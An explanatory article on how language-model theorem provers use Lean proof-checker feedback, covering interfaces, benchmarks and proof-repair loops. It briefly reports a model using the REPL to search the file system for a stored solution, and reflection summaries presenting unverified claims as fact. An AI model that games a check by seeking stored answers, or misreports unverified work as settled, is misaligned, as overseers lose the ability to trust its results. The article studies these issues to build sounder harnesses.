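# Using proof-checker feedback to search for and repair language-model proofs

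## What a proof checker tells a language model

A proof checker, or proof assistant, is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and the checker either confirms that every step follows from the axioms and definitions or rejects the proof. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used. Mathematicians relied on proof checkers long before language models could write proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how they formalized the four colour theorem in Rocq and the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, in HOL Light and Isabelle. Both projects took a great deal of expert labour.

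Since about 2020, language models have taken over part of the work of writing proofs. A model proposes a proof, the checker finds the fault in it, and the model tries again. How well this works depends heavily on what information the checker returns after a failure.

### One theorem in Lean

Take a standard inequality: for all real numbers a, b and c, ab + bc + ca ≤ a² + b² + c². On paper the proof is one line. The sum (a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)² cannot be negative, and expanding it gives exactly twice the right-hand side minus twice the left. A Lean file for the same theorem starts out like this:

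```lean
import Mathlib

theorem products_le_squares (a b c : ℝ) :
    a * b + b * c + c * a ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's library of definitions and proved theorems, which supplies the real numbers and thousands of facts about them. The formal statement runs from `theorem` to `:=` and consists of a name, the variables with their types, and the claim. The proof comes after `by`. Here it is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, which lets the file compile with a warning. Benchmark problems usually come in this form, and the prover has to replace `sorry` with a proof.

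It does so with tactics, commands that close the current goal or turn it into simpler ones. The proof state at any point consists of the goals still open and the hypotheses available for each. Lean prints the initial state of this theorem as `a b c : ℝ`, followed by `⊢` and the inequality. The `⊢` marks what remains to prove.

Tactics can be large programs with bugs, but nobody has to trust them. Each tactic produces part of a fully explicit proof, and the kernel, a small and separate part of the checker, verifies that proof step by step before Lean accepts the theorem. A model can therefore call any tactic with any arguments, and the worst outcome is a rejection. Isabelle and Rocq work similarly. Rocq, like Lean, is based on a dependent type theory, in which a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves, while Isabelle's main variant uses classical higher-order logic.

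Now a first attempt. Mathlib has a tactic called `linarith` for linear arithmetic, and a model in a hurry will often reach for it. It suits goals such as one in a worked example from OpenAI's early prover for Lean, where x − p = 2 − 2p has to follow from p = −(x − 2). Put `linarith` in place of `sorry` in the inequality above, though, and the result is an error. Slightly trimmed (the wording shifts between versions of Mathlib), it looks like this:

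```
Example.lean:5:2: error: linarith failed to find a contradiction
a b c : ℝ
a✝ : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2 < a * b + b * c + c * a
⊢ False
```

The numbers 5:2 give the line and column of the failing tactic, and the rest is the proof state at the moment of failure. The tactic argues by contradiction. It adds the negation of the goal to the hypotheses, under the automatic name `a✝`, then tries to multiply the available inequalities by constants and add them up to get a contradiction such as 0 < 0. It treats a², ab and the other products as six unrelated quantities. The three squares could then all be 0 and the three mixed products all be 1, so there is no contradiction to find. The tactic lacked the fact that squares of differences are never negative. That fact isn't in the message, but a reader who knows some algebra can work it out from where the proof stopped and the hypotheses and goal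 at that point.

### What comes back

The checker's simplest answer is acceptance. This ends the work if no `sorry` remains and a validator, a separate final test, confirms that the file proves the original statement without forbidden shortcuts.

Besides failed tactics, located errors include syntax that Lean cannot parse, arguments of the wrong type, and names it cannot resolve. Unresolved names are easy to act on. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness, the program around a model that supplies tools, context and the control loop. The harness's instructions tell the model that an unknown Mathlib name is usually a wrong or renamed lemma. In that case the name needs correcting, but the idea behind the proof may be fine.

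The checker returns open goals when a proof is valid so far but unfinished. A model can request them by outlining an argument and leaving `sorry` in the gaps, and the h1 harness then reports the unsolved goal at each gap. For instance, induction on a natural number n yields one goal for zero and another for n + 1, with the induction hypothesis available in the second, so the model can see exactly what it still has to prove.

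A timeout, the remaining possible result, carries the least information. The proof may be correct but slow to check, or a tactic may be stuck in an endless search. Lean can limit computation by heartbeats, its own measure of work. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) uses heartbeats because the count does not depend on the machine once the versions of Lean and Mathlib are fixed. The h1 harness instead limits elapsed time, by default to 600 seconds for a fragment and 1,200 for the working file. Timeouts can determine whether a problem is solved. On Erdős problem 125, all sixteen h1 attempts ended in timeouts, while AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate system from Google DeepMind, found a proof.

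### What does not come back

Missing from all of these answers is any judgement of strategy. Suppose the model, after its failure with `linarith`, decides to compare the two sides of the inequality term by term:

```lean
  refine add_le_add (add_le_add ?_ ?_) ?_
```

This step is valid. If three sums of the right shape line up term by term, the totals do too, so Lean applies it and leaves three goals:

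```
⊢ a * b ≤ a ^ 2
⊢ b * c ≤ b ^ 2
⊢ c * a ≤ c ^ 2
```

The new goals look simpler than the original, but they can't be proved. With a = 1 and b = 2, the first becomes 2 ≤ 1. The checker was correct to accept the step that produced these goals, but its output doesn't show that they are unprovable. A prover that measured progress by the absence of errors would count this step as an improvement on the `linarith` attempt, even though the `linarith` attempt was closer to a proof.

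A tactic's failure is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't show whether the statement is false or the tactic just can't prove it. Subtracting 1 from the right-hand side of the inequality makes the statement false (it fails when all three variables are zero), but `linarith` fails on it with the same kind of message. To learn that a statement is false, a prover has to prove its negation, which the checker will verify like any other theorem.

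The checker also cannot compare a statement with what its author meant. If someone typing the running example left out the last product, the statement would become ab + bc ≤ a² + b² + c². This is also true, so Lean would accept a proof of it, but the proof would be of the wrong theorem. Such errors are common enough to matter even in leading research. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on a public collection of formalized conjectures, it produced a short disproof of a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture that was missing a hypothesis. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that a check establishes that a particular formal statement follows in a particular environment, while people must judge fidelity, novelty and significance.

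### Why not let the model check itself?

A model can also review its own proof in ordinary language and point out things a checker leaves out, such as an unpromising plan or a missing term. But a model that misremembers a lemma while writing the proof may well misremember it again while reviewing it, and a fluent wrong argument can pass. The checker's verdict depends on the file and the environment, not on how fluent the argument is.

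Moalla and colleagues' harness periodically has a model summarize failed work for a fresh context, a step known as reflection. They found that some summaries presented an unverified claim as fact, which the next round could then treat as settled. To fix this, they let the model state only the contents of the proof file and the checker's feedback as fact. It has to present everything else as something the prover concluded or tried.

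*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measures how much language models depend on proof-checker feedback by taking it away. On a panel of 72 tasks from advanced mathematical texts, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 36 to 38 per run with all its tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44. Without the two tools that execute Lean code, Gemini solved 1 and Sol solved 4, even though both models kept their files, the informal proof, library search and a budget of $200 per problem. Removing just one of the two tools lowered the scores far less, so the large drop came from having no way to run Lean.

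This test measures more than self-criticism. A single wrong name makes a long Lean file fail, so part of the collapse shows how hard it is, without compiler feedback, to write code that compiles, and some of the rejected files may have contained sound mathematics. The distinction matters less to anyone building a prover, since a file has to compile to count as a proof.

Provers use the checker's output in four main ways, often in combination. A repair loop repeatedly returns a failed proof and its error messages to the model for revision. Tactic search tries candidate tactics one at a time and explores the resulting tree of proof states. Lemma retrieval searches the library for theorems that may help with the current goal. Decomposition splits a theorem into intermediate claims, has the checker confirm that they imply the theorem, and then proves each one separately.

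### From GPT-f to the agents of 2026

Researchers used proof-checker feedback for search before they used it for repair. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI built GPT-f, which used a language model to propose proof steps in Metamath, a minimal system whose proofs spell out every inference. According to Jiang and colleagues, the main Metamath library accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones.

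OpenAI then moved to Lean, with a prover that searched for proofs and trained on those it found. According to OpenAI, a language model suited this task because it can generate the mathematical terms that tactics take as arguments, which can't be chosen from a finite list like moves in chess or Go. For example, the prover proved an olympiad inequality about the sides of a triangle with a single tactic call, generating three squares of differences as hints.

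The other three uses were in print by the end of 2023. LeanDojo added library retrieval. "Draft, Sketch, and Prove" turned informal arguments into formal outlines, and Baldur generated whole proofs and repaired them. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which works in Lean, and a separate geometry system together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the level of a silver medal. Experts had first translated the problems by hand.

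Recent work has shifted from models trained specially for proving to general-purpose models working as agents. In h1, the model edits a file, gets Lean's response after every edit, and can search Mathlib at any point. It continues until a validator accepts the proof or the money runs out. The longest successful attempt took 95 active hours, and one accepted proof ran to 7,124 lines. Other 2026 systems prescribe more of the work in advance, with separate agents for planning and proving. People who build provers disagree about whether that extra structure is still worthwhile.

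### The benchmarks and where they stand

Most of the evidence about provers comes from scores on a handful of problem sets, and the top scores on the older sets are now at or near 100%. One of these is miniF2F, a set of formalized high-school and olympiad problems. Manrique and colleagues report that the best systems at the time solved 29.2% of its test problems when the set appeared in 2021 and 99.6% four years later. In 2026 Mistral's open model Leanstral 1.5 reached 100%, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*.

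*PutnamBench*, from the University of Texas at Austin, draws on the main undergraduate mathematics competition in North America and has 672 problems in Lean, 640 in Isabelle and 412 in Coq. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced it, the methods tested had together solved one Lean problem out of 640. Four systems have since reported solving all 672, including Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*. Solving the last few problems depended partly on people, who first had to correct faulty formal statements. On Vals AI's *ProofBench*, which covers graduate-level material, four models were tied at 100% in late October 2026.

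In autumn 2026, three benchmarks still distinguished stronger provers from weaker ones. FATE-X contains 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of doctoral qualifying exams, 38 of which introduce new definitions. FormalQualBench, from the company Math Inc., has 23 theorems at qualifying-exam level, and the company expected it to approach saturation within a few months. Formal Conjectures is a growing collection of open and solved research problems, and published results usually cover a random sample of 100 with known informal solutions. Two newer projects test longer work. AutoformBench has 341 theorems for which Mathlib lacks much of the supporting theory, and lean-eval's Lean AI formalization leaderboard uses hard theorems, most of them already proved, and accepts solutions from anyone.

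| Benchmark | Best result | Holder and date |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 100% | Leanstral 1.5, July 2026 (The Decoder) |
| PutnamBench (Lean) | 672 of 672 | four systems, by October 2026 (Manrique and colleagues) |
| ProofBench | 100% | four models, October 2026 (Vals AI) |
| FATE-X | 90 of 100 | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, October 2026 (Moalla and colleagues) |
| Formal Conjectures, solved sample | 78 of 100 | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, October 2026 (Moalla and colleagues) |
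| FormalQualBench | 14 of 23 | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, October 2026 (Moalla and colleagues) |
| AutoformBench | 281 of 341 | GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 (Arnal and colleagues) |
| lean-eval | 264 solved | Axiom Prover, November 2026 (lean-eval) |

The h1 results come from one run per problem, a stricter test than pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k independent attempts succeeds. The results still depend on the time limit. Under FormalQualBench's official four-hour limit, the same system solved 11 theorems instead of 14.

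The harder sets are useful because they separate the systems below the top scorer. On FATE-X, Leanstral 1.5 scored 34 and h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90, although Leanstral had a perfect score on miniF2F. On the Formal Conjectures sample, AlphaProof solved 50, a later DeepMind agent 66, and h1 78. AutoformBench has 59 tasks that none of the nine models tested solved.

These numbers will soon be out of date. The leader on lean-eval had 45 solutions in a copy of the lean-eval page from the start of June 2026 and 264 in late November, though the problem set grew in between, so these counts are not success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol has the best scores on FATE-X, FormalQualBench and the Formal Conjectures sample, but on AutoformBench GPT-6 Astra solved 66 tasks that Sol and the seven other models all missed. A new prover will therefore probably have to beat higher scores than the table shows on the three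 sets where Sol leads.

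## Connecting the model to the checker

The simplest way to get feedback from Lean is to save the proof in a file, run Lean on it and read the errors and warnings it prints. This is often enough for a prover that writes complete proofs and makes only a handful of attempts. But each run loads Mathlib again, which takes longer than checking a short proof. A prover also can't return to a state in the middle of a proof and continue from there. Most other interfaces address one or both of these problems.

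### Keeping Lean running

A read-eval-print loop, or REPL, is a program that accepts a command, runs it, prints the result and waits for the next one. Morrison (2023), in *REPL for Lean 4*, announced one that exchanges messages in JSON, a text format for structured data. A command can include an `env` number, which refers to the environment that an earlier command produced, so a prover can load Mathlib once and reuse the result. If loading it produced environment 0, the inequality from the running example goes in like this:

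```json
{"cmd": "theorem products_le_squares (a b c : ℝ) :\n    a * b + b * c + c * a ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2 := by\n  sorry", "env": 0}
```

Without the text positions and the usual warning about `sorry`, the reply is:

```json
{"sorries": [{"goal": "a b c : ℝ\n⊢ a * b + b * c + c * a ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2", "proofState": 0}], "env": 1}
```

Any errors arrive in the same reply, each with its start and end position. The REPL can also read a whole file and list every tactic in it with its goals, according to *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*, the tool's page in Reservoir, Lean's package index.

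A repair loop needs little more than this. LeanInteract wraps the REPL in a Python library and can run several copies in parallel. AxProverBase, a deliberately minimal prover described in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026), uses LeanInteract to get the goal at each remaining `sorry`.

The Kimina Lean Server handles larger volumes of proofs by running many REPLs behind a web service. It takes batches of proofs and returns structured errors for each. The paper *Kimina Lean Server* presents it as a tool for reinforcement learning, but it is equally useful for sampling many whole proofs. A prover that splits proofs into subgoals may need a proof's structure as well as its errors, so *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) extended Kimina to return syntax trees.

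AXLE, a free cloud service from Axiom Math, also works on files. A request contains the Lean code, the tool to run on it and the version of Lean and Mathlib to use. Besides checking proofs, AXLE can turn the gaps in an unfinished proof into separate lemmas. However, it keeps no proof state between requests, and the paper *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) points users who want tactic search to other tools.

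### One tactic at a time

Tactic search has to return to earlier proof states and try other tactics, and the `proofState` number in the REPL's reply makes that possible. Sending `refine add_le_add (add_le_add ?_ ?_) ?_` with proof state 0 produces a new state with the three unprovable goals shown earlier. State 0 remains available, so the search can try another tactic from it without rechecking the earlier part of the proof.

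LeanDojo offers the same kind of interaction from Python, taking a state and a tactic and returning a new state or an error. It also includes training data and a prover that retrieves lemmas. Yao (2026) calls it the default environment for machine learning with Lean in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. It takes more preparation than the REPL. LeanDojo's *Source code for lean_dojo.interaction.dojo* shows that it needs a traced repository, which LeanDojo has already processed to record each file's syntax, and that it then runs a modified copy of the file containing the theorem.

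Pantograph, from Stanford, gives a search program finer control. The program picks an open goal and a tactic, and gets back the new goals or an error. It can also submit the first line of a `calc` block, Lean's notation for a chain of equalities or inequalities, and get back what remains to prove. According to *Pantograph* (2024), LeanDojo could run such a block only as a whole. Pantograph also turns every `sorry` in a draft into a goal, so a prover can write an outline and then search for a proof of each missing part.

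Some goals depend on each other, which complicates a search. Proving 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity leaves the goals 2 ≤ z and z ≤ 5, with z still to choose. Choosing z = 6 solves the first goal and makes the second impossible. Pantograph reports which goals share an unknown and lets the search program determine how to handle them.

A proof built tactic by tactic needs a final check as a whole. In April 2025, Matěj Kripner posted several examples in which the REPL had accepted a proof of 1 = 0, including a theorem that cited itself. Morrison explained that the REPL never sent proofs built in tactic mode to the kernel. The prover described in *Aristotle* (2025) guards against this by writing each finished proof to a self-contained file and running Lean on it. It also checks individual tactics more strictly, which catches many such errors before the final check.

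### The language server as a set of tools

Lean's language server produces the errors and goals that people see in their editor. The project *lean lsp mcp* makes the server's functions available to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The model usually supplies a file, line and column, and can get back the goals at that point, the errors in the file or the definition of a name. One of the project's tools tries several tactics at the same position and returns the goals each would leave, which amounts to a small tactic search.

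*Pantograph* argues that this interface suits people better than machines, because a program has to keep track of cursor positions in a text. The objection makes sense for tactic search, which works with proof states and otherwise needs no text file, but it matters less for a model that is already editing a file. Yao reports that most recent work with general-purpose models uses MCP and this bridge to the language server. A harness can also combine interfaces. The h1 harness, for example, compiles the file after each edit, uses the language server to look up goals and definitions, and has a REPL for testing fragments.

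### Speed, limits and versions

Xin and colleagues compared three ways of checking the same 5,000 competition proofs on a machine with eight virtual CPUs, running eight checks at a time:

| Method | Median time per proof | Proofs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Starting Lean afresh each time | 5.14 s | 1.03 |
| Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 s | 2.13 |
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 2.09 |

All three returned the same verdict on every proof. Keeping Mathlib loaded roughly doubled the throughput. The saving can be larger on other setups. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports about 10 seconds per check.

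Kimina was slightly faster than AXLE because it passes each proof to a REPL that is already running, while AXLE gives each request its own sandboxed process. The sandbox prevents definitions or settings in one proof from affecting the next, contains crashes, and blocks network access and writing to disk. These protections matter because Lean is a full programming language. Moalla and colleagues saw a model use the REPL to search the file system for a stored solution. For proofs written by a model, isolation seems worth the extra 0.3 seconds.

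Adding parallel checks helps only up to the number of processor cores. AXLE's throughput rose from 0.29 proofs per second with one request at a time to 2.09 with eight. With sixteen, it stayed at 2.09, but the median time per proof rose from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds. If the harness limits elapsed time, this slowdown can make a correct proof time out. In a separate test with 64 workers on 72 CPUs, *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) measured an average of 0.164 seconds per proof for Kimina, or about six proofs per second. The two tests used different proofs and Lean versions, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

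How much checking capacity a prover needs depends on its method. In an experiment with GPT-4o and Pantograph, writing three proof outlines per problem instead of one raised the average running time on miniF2F's test problems only from 28 to 36 seconds, and Pantograph's developers concluded that the model was the main bottleneck. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, by contrast, used thousands of CPU cores for a parallel tree search. Spreading a search over many machines is easier if they don't have to store the proof state between requests. In *Aristotle*'s setup, each request contains everything needed to rebuild that state, so any machine can handle it and the operator can add or remove machines as demand changes. Pantograph has no method for joining two proof branches finished on different machines.

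Each check also needs time and memory limits, because a runaway tactic can occupy a worker indefinitely. LeanDojo starts Lean with limits on threads and memory. AXLE lets the caller set the time limit, and in the comparison above, 5 of the 5,000 proofs took more than 150 seconds. The 64-worker test allowed 60 seconds per proof and retried once after a timeout.

The versions of Lean and Mathlib have to stay fixed during a run, since a lemma's name can change between releases and a proof that works in one may fail in the next. The versions also have to match the benchmark. Moalla and colleagues used release 4.27.0 of both for PutnamBench, 4.28.0 for FATE-X and 4.29.1 for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. AXLE serves several versions at once. Pantograph is harder to keep current because it relies on Lean's internals, so a major new version of Lean requires substantial work from its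 maintainers.

### Telling a wrong proof from a broken connection

A check can fail because the proof is wrong or because something around it broke. If the harness reports a lost connection as a failed proof, the model may start rewriting a correct one. The rules in h1 are a good template for keeping the two apart:

- After an ordinary Lean error, the harness keeps the edit and returns the message to the model.
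- After a lost connection, it restarts Lean and repeats the same command once, without asking the model for a new answer.
- After a timeout, it restarts Lean but doesn't repeat the command, which would probably time out again.
- If Lean timed out or crashed while checking an edit, the harness restores the previous version of the file and tells the model so.
- If Lean crashed on a scratch fragment, the file stays as it was. A second such crash in a row interrupts the run.

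Before the first model call, the harness also confirms that Lean can process the original file, so a faulty installation doesn't use up any of the model budget.

Moalla and colleagues let a run resume from its saved state if the model provider or the computing cluster interrupted it, and they don't count this as a new attempt. If Lean fails in the same way three times in a row, however, they count the problem as unsolved. They scored the timeouts on Erdős problem 125 as failures, although they attribute the timeouts to the Lean interface.

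### Small edits or complete rewrites

A harness also determines how the model changes its proof. In AxProverBase, the model can make one round of tool calls and then rewrites the complete proof after each round of feedback. In h1, the model keeps the same file between turns and edits it by specifying a piece of text and its replacement.

Moalla and colleagues ran both harnesses with Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem on 100 PutnamBench problems that Requena and colleagues had selected at random. AxProverBase solved 18, and h1 solved 69, including the same 18. On the 51 problems that only h1 solved, the two harnesses made nearly the same number of calls to the proving model, averaging 287 for AxProverBase and 275 for h1. But AxProverBase generated about 6 million tokens per problem, and h1 about 0.6 million.

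This difference is expensive at the prices the h1 team used, where a million output tokens from this model cost $3 and a million cached input tokens cost 5 cents. The h1 runs read over five times as much input as the AxProverBase runs. But each h1 turn continues the same conversation, so 79% of that input came from the cache, compared with almost none for AxProverBase.

Each full rewrite can also break parts that already worked. Of AxProverBase's failed compilations with Gemini, 42.2% stopped at an invalid library import, before Lean reached the proof. On one Putnam problem from 1972, AxProverBase spent $20 on 287 compilations, of which 175 failed on imports and 84 on syntax. With h1, the same problem took 20 small edits and cost 15 cents. The h1 file already imports all of Mathlib, and the harness undoes any edit that makes the imports invalid.

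Bad imports explain only part of h1's advantage over AxProverBase. With Claude Opus 4.5, they caused just 0.6% of AxProverBase's failed compilations, yet h1 did better in all six model settings the team compared. The extra tools in h1 don't explain the whole gap either. Without library search, the REPL or the language server, h1 still solved 49 problems with Gemini, 31 more than AxProverBase. Local edits and cached context probably explain much of that difference, but the harnesses also have different prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate the causes.

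The harness changed which model did better. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase, but in h1 it solved 69 problems while Opus solved 61 at the same limit. It therefore makes sense to compare models in the harness the prover will use.

In a second comparison, Moalla and colleagues tested h1 against Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which can edit files and run commands. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 of the 100 problems in FATE-X. It solved 73 when they replaced its built-in tools with h1's Lean tools and gave it h1's prompt, and h1 itself solved 83. On the Putnam sample, the scores were 81, 95 and 99, in the same order.

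The first improvement comes from the prompt and the tools together, so it can't be credited to the interface alone, but access to the validator seems to have helped. The team looked at 30 problems that h1 solved but on which unmodified Claude Code stopped normally without a valid proof. In 28 of them, it left a file that the validator rejected. With h1's tools, which include the validator, Claude Code solved 20 of the 30.

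The remaining gap has more to do with what controls the loop. Even with the new tools, Claude Code decides when to stop and how to respond to a rejection, while h1 starts another round with a summary of the failed work. On one FATE-X problem, Claude Code submitted the same unchanged file 170 times. The model in h1 received 17 negative results on that problem, changed the file after each one and eventually solved it.

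h1's developers ran all these comparisons themselves, mostly once per configuration. They made some allowance for Claude Code by restarting runs that failed because of connection errors and giving more time to runs that hit the time limit. The difference between 18 and 69 is far too large to be due to chance. A gap of ten problems in a hundred, from single runs, is weaker evidence, although the ranking was the same on both problem sets.

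## Repairing a failed proof from its error messages

A repair loop starts from a complete proof and keeps revising it until the validator accepts it or the budget runs out:

```text
attempt = write a proof of the statement
while budget remains:
    feedback = Lean's errors and open goals for the attempt
    if there are no errors and no sorry:
        feedback = the validator's result
        if the validator accepts: stop, solved
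    save the attempt with its feedback
    update the notes on earlier failures
    if the search is stuck:
        attempt = write a new proof, using the notes
    else:
        base = choose one of the saved attempts
        attempt = revise base, using its feedback and the notes
stop, unsolved
```

The budget can be a number of rounds, a sum of money or a time limit. Simple loops leave out the notes, the restarts and the choice between saved attempts. In the standard version, each revision replaces the previous proof, even if it is no better. Liu, Yu and He (2026) trace this version to Baldur, a 2023 system for Isabelle, in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*.

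### The running example in three attempts

The first attempt at the inequality was `linarith`, which failed with the hypotheses and the goal `False`. Suppose the model works out that the squares of the differences are missing and tries this:

```lean
  nlinarith [sq_nonnegative (a - b), sq_nonnegative (b - c),
    sq_nonnegative (c - a)]
```

The tactic `nlinarith` extends `linarith` by multiplying hypotheses together before it looks for a contradiction, and the terms in brackets are extra facts for it to use. Lean rejects this version too, because Mathlib has no lemma called `sq_nonnegative`. The message gives the unknown name and its position. The model keeps the tactic and the three differences, and corrects the name:

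```lean
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

Lean accepts this. The lemma `sq_nonneg` states that a square is never negative, so the three hints supply the sum of squares from the proof on paper.

The wrong name was easier to fix than the `linarith` failure, where the model had to supply the missing algebra. Failures of `linarith` are common. In *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026), they made up 23% of the error messages from Kimina-Prover, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, on miniF2F, more than any other kind. Unknown identifiers made up 16% and unsolved goals 14%.

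### What the model gets to see

The mistake in a failed proof may come much earlier than the line where checking fails. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) created failed proofs by swapping one theorem for a similar one, and found that the error could appear far from the swap. A model that sees only the failing line can't trace such an error back to its source. The paper's prompt contains the whole failed proof, the proof state at the error, the failing line and Lean's message.

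The proof state can change how an error message should be interpreted. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the theorem was that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 for every natural number n. The model tried to show that 4ⁿ⁺¹ leaves remainder 4 on division by 12, using induction on the exponent n + 1. Lean reported "unsolved goals" in the zero case, which on its own might just mean that a step was missing, but the goal it printed was `False`. With exponent 0 the power is 1, so the claim fails and no extra tactic could have proved that case. In its next attempt, which Lean accepted, the model instead proved the divisibility of the whole sum by induction on n, starting from 4 + 20 = 24.

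Most systems pass Lean's messages on unedited. *OProver* (2026), a prover trained to revise its own failed proofs, uses the raw text because sorting errors into categories would discard details that a targeted correction needs. Where the messages go in the prompt can matter as well. Li and colleagues trained two versions of a Kimina model, one with each message inserted at the line it refers to and one with all the messages at the end of the proof. On 477 miniF2F problems, each model had one fresh attempt and one repair:

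| Method | Solved after one training pass | Solved after two |
|---|---|---|
| Messages inserted at the line | 279 | 284 |
| Messages at the end | 272 | 246 |

The original model solved 277 with two independent attempts. Repair solved 284 when the messages were inserted at the relevant lines, a small gain, but only 246 when they were at the end. Putting the messages at the end was worse than ignoring them, at least for this model. Larger models are probably better at matching a line number to a line, but inserting the messages takes almost no extra work and is a sensible default.

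### Patching and rewriting

A repair can change a few lines or replace the whole proof. The earlier comparison between h1 and AxProverBase showed that a complete rewrite can use a lot of resources, and most successful repairs don't need one. Li and colleagues inspected 400 Lean-accepted repairs that two of their provers had produced during training. In 381 of them, the new proof kept substantial parts of the failed one.

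Some models write a new proof even when given a failed one to repair. Wang and colleagues gave failed proofs from a small Kimina model to Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover from 2025 that its developers had trained to correct itself with Lean's feedback. It usually wrote a new proof with a different structure and reasoning. An editing tool that accepts only a piece of text and its replacement is a more dependable way to keep a prover's corrections small than an instruction in the prompt.

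Other systems first isolate the part of a proof that fails. According to *Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), *APOLLO* (2025) breaks a failed proof into smaller lemmas and uses additional solvers on the pieces that fail. This keeps the model from changing the parts that already work.

Some errors can be handled without a model. Axiom Math's *repair_proofs*, a tool in the AXLE service, deletes tactics left over after a proof has already closed, tries standard closing tactics at each gap, and can put `sorry` where a proof ends with goals still open. Before its first model call, Liu and colleagues' system similarly tries a few automatic tactics and Lean's built-in lemma search on the theorem. This step accounted for 28% of the theorems the system proved. With the step turned off, the system still did better than either of its models alone, so the step probably helps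 mainly by saving model calls on easy theorems.

### Choosing which failed proof to revise

Liu and colleagues tested how much repair depends on the failed proof it starts from. For one theorem from a Lean formalization of Carleson's theorem, they ran the repair loop five times from each of ten failed proofs, with up to 32 rounds per run. Some of the ten usually led to a correct proof within a few rounds, but two rarely led to one at all. Across nine theorems, the number of rounds needed varied more between starting proofs than between repeated runs from the same one (average standard deviations of 3.4 and 2.4).

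Their system therefore doesn't accept every revision. It works like this:

1. A general-purpose model and a model specialized in Lean each write a proof. If Lean accepts either, the search ends.
2. A language model acting as judge compares the two failed proofs, with their errors, and picks the one that looks easier to finish.
3. The repair model revises that proof. If Lean rejects the revision, the judge compares it with the proof it came from and keeps the better one.
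4. After a set number of rejected revisions in a row, both models write new proofs and the judge chooses again.

The judge assesses how far each proof has progressed, how serious its errors are and whether its overall strategy looks sound. Simply counting errors would work poorly because it would favour dead ends such as the term-by-term step in the running example.

Even in successful runs, the judge rejected 50.4% of the revisions. Many revisions fixed one error and introduced another, or moved away from an approach that had been working. A loop that always continues from the latest version would have kept every revision the judge rejected.

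But later rounds can undo some of that damage, and the judge had only a modest effect on the final score. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a random choice, the pass rate fell from 59.3% to 57.2%, at about the same cost. Li and colleagues instead trained a value model to predict which failed proof was most likely to lead to a correct one. With 256 attempts per PutnamBench problem, selecting proofs this way solved 110 problems, compared with 104 for random selection. With 64 attempts, both methods solved 63. Careful selection seems worth adding to a working repair loop, but it helps much less than repair itself.

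### What to carry over from earlier rounds

OProver's model receives the theorem, some related proofs from a library, its latest attempt and the errors in that attempt, but no earlier attempts or their errors. Li and colleagues' provers work in much the same way, and their input stays about the same length however many rounds they run. The drawback is that the model may repeat a mistake from three rounds ago, because its input no longer includes that mistake.

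AxProverBase gives the clearest measurement of what memory adds. In its loop, a proposer writes the proof, a review stage compiles it and has a second model check it for cheating, and a memory determines what the proposer sees next. Requena and colleagues added these parts one at a time on 100 PutnamBench problems, using Claude Opus 4.5. They started with independent attempts, then let the model see its previous attempt and the errors. This change improved results more than any other component, but the gains tapered off over successive rounds, partly because the model repeated old errors.

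Memory gave the second-largest improvement. Requena and colleagues tried two forms: in one, the model received its last five attempts in full, and in the other, it kept notes that it updated after each failure. With notes, it proved 7% more theorems on average at a 20% lower total cost. The results also varied half as much between runs, although each version ran only twice. Tools for searching the library and the web gave the third-largest improvement.

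In h1, the model works on a file in one conversation and must submit it to the validator by the time its limited turns run out. If the validator rejects the file, a reflection step condenses the conversation into verified progress, lessons from failed approaches and useful lemma names. The model then continues from the same file with this summary in place of the conversation. Successful attempts took up to 1,123 reflections. Moalla and colleagues report that reflection raised the number of PutnamBench problems solved with DeepSeek V4 Flash from 554 to 598, out of 672.

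They also varied how many turns the model gets between reflections, with a limit of $20 per problem on the Putnam sample and $50 on FATE-X:

| Turns between reflections | 100 Putnam problems (Gemini 3 Flash) | 100 FATE-X problems (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

With one turn, the model starts from a new summary after every step. It can't reuse cached input, and each solved problem costs about twice as much as with ten turns. With 200 turns, 86% of the input comes from the cache, so each turn is cheap, but the model solves fewer problems. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to models getting worse as their context fills up. Ten turns did better than either extreme on both problem sets, but three values don't locate the best setting precisely, and it surely depends on the model.

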